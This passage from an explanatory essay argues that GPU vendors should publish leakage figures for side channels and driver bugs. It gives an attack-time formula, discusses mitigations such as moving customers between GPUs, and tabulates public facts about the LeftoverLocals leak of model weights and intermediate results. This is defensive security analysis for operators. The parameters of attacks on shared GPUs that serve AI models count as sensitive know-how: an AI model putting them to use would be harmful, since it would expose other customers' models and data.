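If a driver update cuts *ε* to a tenth, the attacker needs 100 times as many measurements. The nine-hour attack on a small fine-tuned add-on would then take about 38 days.

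A customer could use that information to judge its own risk. If it retrains the add-on every two weeks, an attacker never gets enough measurements of one version. But 38 days of protection does little for a large model that stays in service for a year.

### What a bulletin would have to publish

To estimate how long an attack would take, an operator needs the size of the secret, the number of measurements per bit and the number of measurements the attacker can make each second:

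time = bits in the secret × measurements per bit ÷ measurements per second.

The operator can then compare this time with how long an attacker is likely to share the chip with a victim. Moving customers between GPUs every few hours would interrupt a nine-hour attack, although an attacker who later shared a GPU with the same victim could resume it.

A vendor would also have to publish the test conditions, because a figure from a quiet machine running a known model could be far too pessimistic for a busy server. The table shows that operators still lack some of this information even for LeftoverLocals, one of the best-documented GPU leaks.

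| What the operator needs | What is public for LeftoverLocals |
|---|---|
| The data exposed | Contents of local memory, including weights and intermediate results |
| The amount exposed | About 5.5 MB per run of the listener on a Radeon RX 7900 XT, and 181 MB per query |
| What the attacker needs | A program on the same GPU while the victim is using it, and a copy of the model to recover text |
| Observations needed | About one successful capture per token |
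| Error rate | No figure |
| Results on other cards | No comparable measurements |
| The cost of the fix | A slowdown on shared GPUs, but AMD gives no figure |

For a timing channel, the bulletin should also state how the signal changes under MIG, MPS and time-slicing, and when other programs are running. It should give the success rate with each measurement count, because operators learn little from "100,000 measurements" unless they know whether the attack then works half the time or nearly always.

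Even with complete leakage figures, operators couldn't rank side channels and driver bugs on one scale. A use-after-free has no meaningful leakage rate, because an attacker who gains control of the machine can copy data as fast as the hardware allows. An operator would still have to weigh a likely attack that exposes everything against an unlikely or invisible one that exposes a little each hour. A reasonable approach is to install driver updates promptly on shared machines and use leakage figures for separate decisions about settings and placement.

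Vendors have reasons to hesitate before publishing a measured count. It becomes out of date when someone improves the attack, and customers may take it as a guarantee. Detailed results could also help attackers choose the most vulnerable chip, though this objection is weaker once researchers have published the figures.

Publishing the figures needn't require much new research. NVIDIA already asks researchers for a working demonstration, and engineers who reproduce a timing attack have to count its successes and failures to know whether it works.
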